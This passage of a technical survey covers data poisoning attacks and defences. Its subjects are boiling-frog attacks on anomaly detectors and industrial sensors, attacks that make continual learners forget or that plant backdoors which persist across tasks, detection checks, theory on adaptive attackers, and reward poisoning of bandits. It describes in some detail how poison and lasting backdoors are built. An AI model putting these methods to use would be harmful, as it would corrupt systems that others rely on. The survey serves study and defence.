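Gradual poisoning works because each week's poison makes the retrained detector more likely to accept the next week's. In the first week, the extra traffic is too small to raise many alerts, so most of it enters the training data. The retrained detector then treats variation along the route as slightly more normal. The next week's extra traffic is larger, but it leaves a smaller residual than it would have under the original model, so the detector learns from it too. The centroid detector has the same weakness. The last poison in a three-radius shift lies almost four radii from the original centre, so the detector would have rejected it at the start.

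*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules greatly increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* likewise reports that gradual attacks need much less extra traffic than short ones and take only moderately longer.

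A boiling frog attack is online but need not be adaptive, because the attacker can choose the growth rate before starting and never look at the detector. Regular retraining helps the attacker here, even though they control only one hub. Keeping more than four directions didn't solve the problem. Members of the same group later built a more resistant detector called ANTIDOTE.

### Detectors in industrial plants

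Gradual poisoning was much less successful in the first test on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors based on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings well but makes larger errors on unusual ones, and the detector raises an alert when the error is large enough.

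The attacker in this study has taken over a sensor and wants to report a false value later, for instance that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the control system keeps filling it until it overflows. To prepare, they send false readings that move gradually towards that value. These readings must not raise an alert or cause the retrained detector to flag normal data. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

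Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of choosing the poison. The simpler one starts with a normal signal and moves it in steps towards the planned attack, taking a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alert. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poison would affect the detector's error on the planned attack.

Neither method could hide any of ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for security research. When the researchers made the attacks weaker, four went undetected. The detector had missed one of these even without poisoning, but a stricter alert threshold caught it. The other three needed only one or two poisoned samples, but they failed when the detector also monitored two related signals.

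Kravchik and Shabtai offer two explanations. Physical laws tie the readings together, so a false water level may not fit the flow into the tank. Their networks were also small, and changing them enough to accept the attack tended to cause errors on normal data. The size of the attacks also mattered. Most pushed a reading far beyond anything in the training data, in one case to 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1.

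The follow-up studies were less reassuring. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested seven of the same ten attacks. The simpler method could hide all seven from a detector that processed two time steps at once, and six when the detector processed 10 to 30.

The new study left out the attacks on flow and pressure sensors, including the most extreme ones. It also recreated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, and none changed a reading by more than the width of its normal range. The researchers didn't test these differences separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most. But the new detectors monitored three or four signals each, so adding related signals isn't a dependable defence by itself.

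The attacks could be slow, and in tests on artificial signals the attacker often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that the system may change in the meantime and make the poison useless, or that an operator may notice the attack.

The detector's settings also strongly affected how easy it was to poison. For one attack that gradually lowered a reported water level, one or two poisoned signals were enough at the standard alert threshold. With the threshold halved, both methods failed unless the detector looked at only two time steps at once. An even lower threshold still caused no false alarms on the study's data. Running two detectors side by side, one looking at short sequences and one at long ones, also made poisoning harder. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned signals to fool the first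 detector alone and 5 to fool the second, but 62 to fool both.

These experiments used recorded or artificial data, so the equipment couldn't react to the false readings. In a real plant, the control system would respond by opening valves or changing flows, which would change the readings of other sensors too. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant. They designed four attacks to cause a safety shutdown in a different part of the plant from the compromised sensor, some time after the false readings had ended.

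Poisoning with between 4 and 11 signals hid all four attacks until it was too late for the operator to respond. But the attacker needed two additional models, trained on data from many simulated runs. One predicted how other sensors would react to each false reading, because the detector would otherwise detect the side effects. The other estimated the risk of a shutdown, because the poison could shut the plant down too early. The attacker sent poison only when that risk was low and launched the final attack only when it was high. They therefore had to watch the plant continuously, even though they had calculated the poison beforehand.

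An attacker who knows less about the detector would do worse. Kravchik and colleagues tested poison designed for an autoencoder on a different type of neural network, and it failed in all 70 configurations. The poison reduced the second network's error on the planned attack by a similar amount, but not enough to avoid an alert.

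## Poisoning models that learn one task after another

An anomaly detector can forget old traffic because it only has to recognise what is normal now, but many other models have to keep what they learned earlier. A classifier that learns ten new kinds of object should still recognise the first ten, even if its owner has deleted the original photos. Kluss and Bunzel (2026) explain in *Catastrophic Learning* that this requires a balance between stability, which means keeping old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn new things. An attacker can try to upset this balance so that the model forgets what it knew or fails to learn new things, or can use the model's stability to keep a backdoor in place.

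### Penalties and replay

One way to protect old abilities is to penalise movement away from the old model, as in the update rule that Hu and Duan analyse. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a classic method of this kind, puts the heaviest penalty on changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead discourages changes in the model's predictions.

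A model with a single parameter shows what a penalty does to poison. Suppose the best value for task $t$ on its own is $a_t$ and the old model's value is $w_{t-1}$. If the loss and the penalty are half the squared distance from these two values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the update is

$$w_t = \frac{a_t + \lambda w_{t-1}}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose also that the correct value is always 0, and that an attacker poisons one task so that its best value becomes 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the model moves to 5, and each clean task afterwards halves the error. With $\lambda = 9$, the model moves only to 1, but each clean task removes just a tenth of the error, so about a third remains after ten clean tasks. A stronger penalty therefore makes the initial error smaller but makes it last longer, and the errors of the poisoned model and all later models add up to 10 in both cases.

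The other main approach is replay, in which the learner mixes old examples into the data for each new task. Some learners store a small set of real examples. Others train a generator to imitate the old data, so they don't have to store any.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that each method can also preserve an attack. A penalty protects a backdoor if the important parameters already contain it. A memory that contains poison repeatedly exposes the model to it. Some learners add a new module for each task and freeze the old ones, which can make a backdoor in a frozen module hard to remove. Replay also lets attackers target the generator and the software that chooses which examples to replay.

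### Making a model forget

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) is an attack on learners that use a penalty. The attacker has the current model and the next task's data, but no data from earlier tasks, and doesn't know which penalty the learner uses.

The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old data by adjusting artificial images until the model assigns them to the old classes, while keeping the images reasonably smooth and consistent with statistics stored in the network. The attacker then looks for small changes to the new images that will make the model do badly on the reconstructed ones after training. This is a two-level problem like the one a one-shot attacker faces, simplified by simulating only one training step at a time. The attack works even though the simulation leaves out the learner's penalty, and it causes about as much forgetting when it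 uses the reconstructed images as when it uses the real old data.

Abbasi and colleagues tested five penalty methods on three image datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photos and was split into ten tasks. They poisoned every image in the last task and measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on each earlier task since the model first learned it. With EWC, forgetting rose from 5.2 points when the last task was clean to 12.6 points when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, and to 29.1 points with a limit of 30%.

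Some of the damage at the higher limit came from the noise itself. Random noise caused no extra forgetting at 10% but raised forgetting to 12.2 points at 30%. With another penalty method, random noise at 30% caused more forgetting than the designed attack, 25.5 points compared with 21.6. Designing the poison around the model seems to matter most when the attacker can make only small changes.

The attack also lowers accuracy on the new task, which could reveal the attack. In a more cautious version, the attacker tries to preserve that accuracy. With EWC and the 30% limit, this version caused 24.7 points of forgetting, but accuracy on the new task was only 42.2%, compared with 68.3% for clean data. An owner who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably notice. Strengthening the penalty reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model much worse overall.

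This attacker acts only once, partway through the sequence and after examining the model. Like an adaptive attacker, they benefit from what they observe.

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) designed an attack on generated replay in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*. The attack leaves the current task unharmed and causes forgetting only once the learner has moved on to another task. The attacker can alter the data for each task as it arrives but can't see the victim's models, so they train substitute models of their own.

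The attacker adds a faint trigger, different for each image, to some images and gives those images wrong labels. The classifier learns to make mistakes only when it sees a trigger, so its accuracy on clean images stays high. The learner also trains a generator on the same data. The generator tends to lose the triggers because they vary in complicated ways, but it still produces images with the wrong labels. During the next task, the learner no longer has the original data and replays these generated images instead, so the classifier learns the wrong labels for ordinary images.

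Kang and colleagues tested whether generators lose such triggers. When 90% of the training images contained one, only about 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square, by contrast, appeared in almost the same share of generated images as of training images. An ordinary backdoor trigger like this square would therefore have survived replay, and the attack would not have caused forgetting.

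On handwritten digits split into five tasks, the attacker mislabelled 25% of each task's images. Another 15% had correct labels but contained triggers made for other images, which taught the classifier to respond to a trigger only in the image it was made for. Accuracy on each new task was close to 100%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, though clean replay had also worked less well there.

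The effect of smaller amounts of poison is less certain. When the attacker reduced both shares to 5%, accuracy on earlier digits stayed above 70%. In another test with the same shares but a substitute classifier of a different design, accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Filtering outliers from the replayed images helped a little, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%.

An insider may not need to change any data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. This isn't strictly poisoning, but it causes the same kind of damage. To pass routine checks, the attacker must replay the usual number of examples and keep the mix of classes close to normal.

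The attacker reads a log of the model's recent losses and shifts replay towards the classes with the highest losses, so the others are replayed less. In one version, the replay mix can differ from normal by at most 0.1 in total variation distance. With ten equally common classes, that is enough for the attacker to stop replaying one class altogether and replay another twice as often. A second version limits the difference by another measure and keeps every class in the mix.

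Sharshar and colleagues tested the attack on four replay methods and four image datasets, with a memory of 500 examples. On CIFAR-10, the second version reduced the final accuracy of standard replay from 50.4% to 29.3%, and that of the most accurate method from 65.2% to 34.2%. The first version usually did more damage but was more likely to exceed the warning levels the researchers had set for audits.

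This attacker is adaptive because they use the model's losses to choose what to replay next. The attack has no effect without useful information about those losses, and it can't be used directly on a learner that has no replay memory.

### Blocking later learning

Making a model forget earlier tasks reduces its stability. Kluss and Bunzel instead attacked plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, by poisoning one task so that the model would learn a later one badly. Their example is a system that learns to recognise new types of cancer as researchers discover them.

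Their simplest attack gives the images in one task the label of a class that the model hasn't been trained on yet. For example, the attacker labels every handwritten 2 as a 9 before the model has trained on any real 9s. By the time it trains on real 9s, it has already learned to label 2s as 9s. The attacker needs only the data for the current task and the name of a future class, and doesn't need to see the model.

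The experiments treated each class as its own task and covered different pairs of poisoned and later tasks. On handwritten digits, the attack reduced accuracy on the later class by up to 62% in iCaRL, a learner that uses stored examples. On CIFAR-10, the largest reduction was 40%, in a learner that adds a new module for each task.

A second attack keeps the labels but replaces the images with images of the future class. On the digits, it did the most damage when the attacker poisoned the first task and the future class came last. On CIFAR-10, its effect on the future class varied between learners, but it consistently caused forgetting of up to about 25%. The attacker must already have images that the learner will see later.

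Four other attacks make slight changes to images, using a copy of the model to calculate them. Two of them poison the new task, and accuracy on that task usually fell to almost zero. The other two poison the task before it and were much less effective. With one, the later task became easier to learn in five of eight tests with iCaRL. The other had mixed effects, and accuracy on the later task typically fell by no more than 10%.

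The attacks that used the most information about the model were therefore not the best at blocking a future task. The comparison is uneven, though, because the label attack changed every example in its task and would be obvious to anyone who looked at the images. The other attacks changed fewer than half of the images, and only slightly.

### Keeping a backdoor through later tasks

Learning new tasks can also make a backdoor stop working. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. The attacks worked at first but failed after the model learned two or three more tasks. The backdoors in language models that survived post-training were more durable, but those models and their later training were very different.

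Guo and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that change least. In one small network, the parameters changed by an average of 5.46 under penalties and 9.21 under replay, on their scale. They also found that different tasks relied on mostly different neurons. In a larger network, the neurons that mattered most for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 during later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones.

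The attack puts the backdoor in neurons that stay stable as the model learns later tasks. The attacker controls the training of one task, adds a trigger to about 5% of its images, and finds the parameters that matter most for classifying the clean images. During training, the attacker directly adjusts those parameters so that the model responds to the trigger. The backdoor keeps working even if the data for later tasks is completely clean, because training on those tasks leaves most of these parameters largely unchanged. When the researchers put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the second task.

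The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average across six continual-learning methods, three image datasets and two network designs, and 82% of the time in the worst case. A similar attack used a baseball player's name to make a text classifier label hockey posts as baseball posts. It still worked 85% of the time after ten tasks.

These attackers can do much more than add poison to a dataset. In the attack just described, they control the training process for a whole task. In a second version, they secretly alter the code that calculates the loss, and the learner runs this code for every task. The study therefore shows that continual learning can preserve a backdoor, but not that an attacker who controls only the data could plant one that lasts as long.

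### One poisoned task and no access to the model

Most earlier attacks on continual learners also required a lot of access. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) compared six of them in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. All but one, Kang and colleagues' attack on generated replay, required access to either the model or data from several tasks.

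Pawlak and colleagues gave their attacker access to only one task's data. This attacker can't see the model and doesn't know when the learner will use the poisoned data. The attack applies a standard image distortion, such as blurring, and leaves the labels unchanged.

Blurring every image in the task does some damage, but blurring the images in only half of the classes is often worse. The model can then use the blur to tell many of the classes apart, so training does less to teach it what the objects look like. The researchers suggest that this false clue also makes later tasks harder to learn.

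One test of the attack split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), distorting one of that task's two classes reduced final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. The damage spread because the model learned the poisoned task in isolation; when a model was trained on all five tasks at once with the same poison, accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed.

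The results with EWC were less clear. The same attack reduced accuracy on earlier tasks from 11.6% to 3.7% but didn't reduce it on later ones. Even without poison, the model trained with EWC had forgotten most of the earlier tasks, so there was little accuracy left for the attack to reduce.

With LwF, increasing the strength of the penalty tenfold more than doubled the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks but reduced the loss on later tasks by about two-fifths. The model's owner can't choose the best setting without knowing which tasks matter more.

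The attack can be hard to notice because owners often test a new task on examples set aside from the same data. If the attacker has distorted those examples too, the model appears to do well. Pawlak and colleagues also built a detector that measures how much the network's internal activity changes during a task. It caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half. But 92% of the tasks in the test were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate overall, or more accurate.

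This attacker makes up for their lack of information by using far more poison. On CIFAR-100, the attack worked well when they distorted every image in half of the task's classes, which came to 5% of the full dataset. It was much weaker when they distorted only 80% of those images. An attacker who supplies a whole task could poison that much data, but one who contributes a few examples to a large collection could not. The attack is also less useful against learners that store examples from earlier tasks, because those clean images counteract the poison.

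An attacker can therefore harm a continual learner without adapting, or even seeing the model, if they control most of a task and the learner has no old examples to compare it with. The random-noise tests in *BrainWash* suggest that seeing the model helps more when the changes have to be small. None of these studies compared the same attacker, on the same budget, with and without access to the model, so they don't show exactly how much that access helps.

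### When a penalty can protect the learner

These experiments can't show whether a better penalty would have stopped the attacks. Hu and Duan studied this mathematically by treating the problem as a game. For each task, the learner chooses a penalty and an adaptive attacker chooses how to change the data:

$$\min_{H_t}\;\max_{\eta_t}\;\mathcal{R}_t(w_t) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \eta_t \rVert^2 \le M$$

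The matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty in each direction, $\eta_t$ is the change the attacker makes to the data, and $M$ is their budget for one task. The quantity $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the model's extra loss on all the tasks so far, compared with the best single model for them. The attacker knows the current model and dataset. If they add only random noise, their best plan is roughly to concentrate it in the direction the model is most sensitive to.

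Hu and Duan distinguish attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long training continues. It is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks, $T$. It is shifted if it moves the data in a consistent direction on average, and non-shifted if it adds only noise that averages to zero. They then ask whether the extra loss is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the number of tasks grows.

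| How often | Size | Shift | Can a penalty-based learner guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Yes, with a check on each update |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Yes, and a better penalty speeds up learning |

The one-parameter model helps explain these results. Suppose the learner increases the penalty with each task, using $\lambda = t-1$ for task $t$. Its parameter is then the average of the best values for all the tasks so far. If the attacker shifts the best value by 3 in a third of the tasks, the average will be off by 1 however many tasks there are. If the attacker adds only noise with variance $M$ to the best value in every task, the average has variance $M/T$ after $T$ tasks. This variance shrinks to zero if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$, but not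 if $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

A different penalty can't solve the problem of frequent shifts, because the learner can't tell tampered data from real changes in the world. A penalty strong enough to resist the poison would also stop the model adapting to those changes. Gradual attacks on anomaly detectors exploit the same uncertainty.

The theorem shows that, for some problems, no penalty gives a guarantee. It doesn't show that every such attack will succeed, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of defence, such as comparing new data with trusted examples from earlier tasks.

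### Comparing consecutive updates

If attacks are rare, the learner can try to find and reject the poisoned tasks. It could look for unusually large changes in the model, but such a change might come from either a poisoned task or a clean task that is correcting damage from an earlier attack.

Hu and Duan solve this by comparing the last two updates in a way that cancels out everything that happened before them. With one parameter and a constant penalty, their score simplifies to

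$$d_t = \bigl|(1+\lambda)(w_t-w_{t-1}) - \lambda(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\bigr| = |a_t-a_{t-1}|$$

The learner can therefore work out how much the two latest tasks disagree, even though it has deleted the data for the earlier one. In the example with $\lambda = 9$, the poisoned task moves the model by only 1, but the score is 10. The score is 10 again after the next clean task, because that task disagrees with the poisoned one. It then returns to zero, although the model hasn't fully recovered.

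The learner raises an alarm when the score is much higher than its recent average. Since it can't tell which of the two tasks is poisoned, it discards both updates and restores the model it had before them. This usually throws out a clean task, which is acceptable if attacks are rare. If the attacker poisons most tasks, the learner would reject almost everything.

An attacker can still make changes that are too small to raise an alarm. For a version with a fixed mathematical threshold, Hu and Duan proved that the remaining extra loss is at most proportional to

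$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. With ten poisoned tasks, the limit is 100 times lower after 10,000 tasks than after 100. A patient attacker who shifts the data slightly in every task could keep the score low, but that would be a frequent shifted attack, for which the guarantee doesn't hold.

The researchers tested the check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They split each dataset into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them, chosen at random. The check detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to what the model achieved without poison. The model's accuracy alone gave little sign of the attacks. For a model with a million parameters, the full method would have to store about three trillion numbers in memory, so a large model would need an approximation.

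When noise is frequent but has no shift, the learner can't reject every suspicious task, though the noise gradually averages out. The learner is still vulnerable if the attacker concentrates the noise in a direction about which the clean data contain little information. Hu and Duan therefore adjust the penalty separately in each direction so that none is much more vulnerable than the others. In their tests, the model learned faster under attack with this penalty than with EWC.

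The benefit of replay depended on how often the attacker acted. When only ten tasks were poisoned, iCaRL did better than EWC without the check, because its stored examples were mostly clean and kept the model from drifting too far. Under frequent attacks, iCaRL did much worse than the methods that used penalties. Hu and Duan attribute this to its lack of a penalty, which left the model more sensitive to the attacker's noise.

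The positive guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The proofs cover only linear regression, with an attacker who can change only the labels. They also assume that every task follows the same underlying rule, whereas people often use continual learning because the tasks differ. A real change between two tasks would raise the score, so the check could reject useful new data. Finally, whether an attack counts as frequent or infrequent depends on what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, so an owner who has found ten poisoned tasks among 100 can't tell which kind it is.

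## What observing the data or the learner is worth in theory

The experiments on continual learning left open how much an attacker gains by watching the data or the learner, and two theoretical results on this question seem to disagree. Blanc and Valiant proved that if the number of possible examples is finite, a learner can collect enough extra data to cancel any advantage an attacker gains from reading the training data before corrupting it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, argued that watching a learner while it trains can make an attack exponentially faster.

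### Reading the sample before corrupting it

Blanc and Valiant's two one-shot attackers can each corrupt a share $\eta$ of the data. The sample-adaptive attacker corrupts the sample after reading it, while the oblivious attacker corrupts the distribution before the learner draws its examples independently from it.

To cover other kinds of tampering, the theorem gives every change a price. Turning an example $x$ into $y$ costs $\rho(x, y)$, and an infinite price rules a change out. The sample-adaptive attacker can turn the sample $S$ of $m$ examples into any $S'$ with an average cost of at most 1:

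$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho(S_i, S'_i) \le 1$$

For the oblivious attacker, the same limit applies to the expected cost of changing a random draw. If every change costs $1/\eta$, the attacker can replace a share $\eta$ of the examples with any others. If the attacker can only alter labels, every other change has infinite cost.

The learner's protection is simple. Take an algorithm that needs $n$ examples and works against the oblivious attacker. Collect a larger sample of $m$ examples, pick $n$ of them at random, and run the algorithm on those. The sample-adaptive attacker can then achieve almost exactly what the oblivious attacker could achieve against the original algorithm, provided that the larger sample has size

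$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\epsilon^4}\right)$$

The $O$ omits a constant factor. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest possible difference between the two attackers' chances of causing any particular outcome. The number $d$ counts the values that an attacker could give a single example, including its original value. It is 2 if the attacker can only delete examples, or only flip labels between two classes. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, $d$ is the number of possible examples. That may be enormous, but $m$ grows only with the square of its logarithm, so doubling the number of bits that describe an example quadruples $m$.

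### Why a random subsample is enough

A sample-adaptive attacker can produce data that no single oblivious plan can imitate. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the attacker can change half of them. The attacker counts the two values and changes every instance of the rarer one. The learner receives either all 0s or all 1s, each half the time. Independent draws from one source can't be guaranteed to all match unless the source always gives the same value.

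However, an oblivious attacker could flip a coin in advance to choose between a source that produces only 0s and one that produces only 1s. Both sources are within the budget, and the learner's data would look exactly the same as under the sample-adaptive attack. Always using the more damaging source does at least as much harm as choosing at random, so an oblivious attacker who doesn't randomize can do at least as much harm as the sample-adaptive attacker.

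Blanc and Valiant showed that they could break up any sample-adaptive attack in this way once the learner takes a random subsample. They do this by revealing $k$ random examples from the corrupted data. In the coin-flip case, one example is enough to tell which plan the attacker followed. In general, once enough examples are known, the $n$ examples the learner uses become nearly independent, with an error of roughly $\sqrt{n^2 \ln d / k}$.

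Revealing too many examples splits the attack into so many cases that some would exceed an oblivious attacker's budget. This causes a second error of roughly $n\sqrt{k \ln d / m}$. Setting $k$ to about $n^2 \ln d/\epsilon^2$ reduces the first error to about $\epsilon$. Keeping the second error that small then requires an $m$ of about $n^2 k \ln d/\epsilon^2$, which works out to the size in the theorem.

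### The price in data

With $n = 100$, $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, even before including the constant. The result proves that a finite sample is enough, but it isn't a practical guide to how much data to collect.

The attacker's budget is a fixed share of the data, so it also grows with the sample. The comparison therefore fits attackers who supply a steady proportion of what the learner collects. An attacker who can plant only a fixed number of poisoned examples would control a shrinking share as the sample grows.

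Blanc and Valiant used a simple task to prove that no method can avoid the extra data altogether. A source produces an unknown set of values, all equally often, and the learner has to estimate how many there are, knowing only that there are at most $M$. A source with few values soon repeats itself, so repeats help the learner estimate the number. About $\sqrt{M}$ draws are enough against an oblivious attacker who removes half of the source's values, because repeats still appear. A sample-adaptive attacker who can delete half of the sample deletes the repeats, and the learner then needs close to $M$ draws. If $M$ is a million, the learner needs roughly a thousand draws against the oblivious attacker and roughly a million against the adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

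For some tasks, the learner has to square its sample size, and the theorem guarantees that the fourth power is always enough if $d$ and $\epsilon$ stay fixed. The true worst case lies between the two. For a standard test of the mean of a Gaussian distribution, earlier work that Blanc and Valiant cite found that the sample size rises from $n$ to about $n^{4/3}$. Blanc and Valiant also proved that subsampling needs more data as $\ln d$ grows, but other methods might not.

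If an attacker can insert any of infinitely many possible examples, $\ln d$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a task where this matters. Each possible source mostly produces the same uninformative point, sometimes a random number from a hidden finite set, and very rarely a label that identifies the set. Without an attacker, the learner only has to wait for a label.

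An earlier theorem implies that this task remains solvable when an oblivious attacker adds data, but a sample-adaptive attacker can defeat every learner, however much data the learner collects. The attacker looks at the numbers in the sample and inserts labels for a different set that also contains them. This false set is much smaller than the true set if the true set is huge, and much larger if the true set is small. The learner then sees two kinds of label that fit the data equally well. An oblivious attacker would have to choose the false labels before seeing the numbers they had to fit.

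Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and data on a computer can take only finitely many values. Their result doesn't contradict the equivalence, but it shows that for attackers who add data, the extra sample size must depend in some way on the number of possible examples. Deletion is different, because $d$ is 2 even when there are infinitely many possible examples. In this task, an oblivious attacker can already defeat the learner by removing the labels.

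### Bandits, where the learner chooses its data

In all of these tasks, the clean data doesn't depend on what the learner does. A multi-armed bandit algorithm is perhaps the simplest learner for which this isn't true. In each round it chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a reward for that arm only. A news site might use one to choose which article to show, with a click as the reward. The algorithm has to try every arm often enough to find the best one without wasting too many rounds on the others.

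Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees the chosen arm and its reward in each round and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose an inferior target arm almost all the time. One of the learners they attacked usually picks the arm with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. Whenever it picks arm $i$ instead of the target $K$, the attacker reduces the reward just enough to ensure that

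$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_K - 2\beta$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_K$ are the averages the learner observes, and $\beta$ is a safety margin that shrinks as the learner tries the target more often.

This attack needs little total change to the rewards because it affects which arms the learner picks next. Once the other arms look worse than the target, the learner rarely picks them, so the attacker rarely has to change another reward. If the learner explores less over time, as is common, the total change over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles it. Making the target look better instead would require far more total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

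The attacker can get this slow growth without tracking the averages. Jun and colleagues also considered an attacker who subtracts the same amount $A$ whenever the learner picks any arm except the target. This attack works if $A$ is larger than the biggest gap between the target's true average and another arm's, and the total amount subtracted also grows with $\log T$. The attack fails if $A$ is too small and subtracts more than necessary if $A$ is too large. An attacker who tracks the rewards doesn't have to guess $A$ and subtracts less in total.

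Knowing the algorithm can help more. An attacker who knows $T$ in advance can reduce the growth to about $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB, an algorithm that gives rarely tried arms a bonus. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) also achieves this rate and proves a nearly matching lower bound. However, *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces a detection method that easily catches earlier attacks on UCB and on the simpler learner.

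The attacker needs to see which arm the learner chose before changing the reward. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) constructed an attack that works on any bandit algorithm that would otherwise learn well, without knowing which algorithm it is. The total change it makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically over time. Other researchers had designed algorithms that resist attack, but they assumed the attacker must corrupt the rewards before the learner chooses an arm. Liu and Shroff attribute the opposite conclusions to this difference in timing.

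They also studied an offline attacker, who waits until the learner has stored a batch of rewards and alters them just before the learner updates. The news site might record clicks all day and update its algorithm at night. For several common algorithms, finding the smallest effective change is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve quickly.

Suppose the site has shown one article 900 times with an average score of 0.6, and the attacker's article 100 times with an average of 0.5. The attacker can minimise the sum of the squared changes by raising each of the 100 scores by 0.09 and lowering each of the 900 by 0.01. Both averages are then 0.59, and a slightly larger change puts the attacker's article ahead.

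This attacker sees the whole batch, so they have no uncertainty about the data. But they only control what the site shows after the next update. The site will then collect many new scores for the attacker's article, and the article's average will fall back towards 0.5 unless the attacker returns. The online attacker has to act without knowing future rewards but can keep the learner in the state they want.

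### Measuring the gap

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attackers directly in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They mainly studied models that learn from a record of earlier rounds in their input, without changing their parameters, but also tested ordinary bandit algorithms. Each test had five arms and 500 rounds, and the attacker could alter the reward in a random share of the rounds. The fixed attacker always added the same amount to a given arm's reward. The adaptive attacker was a small neural network that took the learner's past choices and the true rewards as input.

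The table shows how much reward Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Without an attack it lost about 9, and choosing arms at random would lose about 167 on average. The ranges cover attackers trained against two different learners.

| Rounds poisoned | Loss under fixed attackers | Loss under adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27–28 | 91–103 |
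| 20% | 52 | 75–92 |
| 40% | 94–106 | 90–104 |

Adapting more than tripled the damage when 10% of rounds were poisoned, but made no clear difference at 40%. A likely reason is that the fixed attacker could already mislead the learner at the higher rate. The budget limited the fixed change to about 3 on any one arm, which moves that arm's average by about 0.3 when 10% of rounds are altered and by 1.2 when 40% are. The true averages all lay between 0 and 1, so a change of 1.2 can make the worst arm look like the best.

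The gap didn't disappear for every learner. At 40%, a model that Sasnauskas and colleagues had trained to withstand fixed attackers lost 23 to 30 against those attackers and 81 to 88 against adaptive ones.

The figures for adaptive attackers are uncertain, with margins of ±22 to ±35 for Thompson sampling. Observation may not account for the whole gap, because the adaptive attacker could also vary its changes from round to round and the fixed attacker couldn't.

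### Steering an agent through its environment

A bandit algorithm can choose any arm in any round. In most reinforcement learning, an agent's actions also determine which states it reaches next, so an attacker may have to steer the agent to a state before influencing what it learns there.

Zhang and colleagues attacked Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of values. The entry $Q(s, a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

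$$Q_{t+1}(s_t, a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\Bigl(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1}, a')\Bigr)$$

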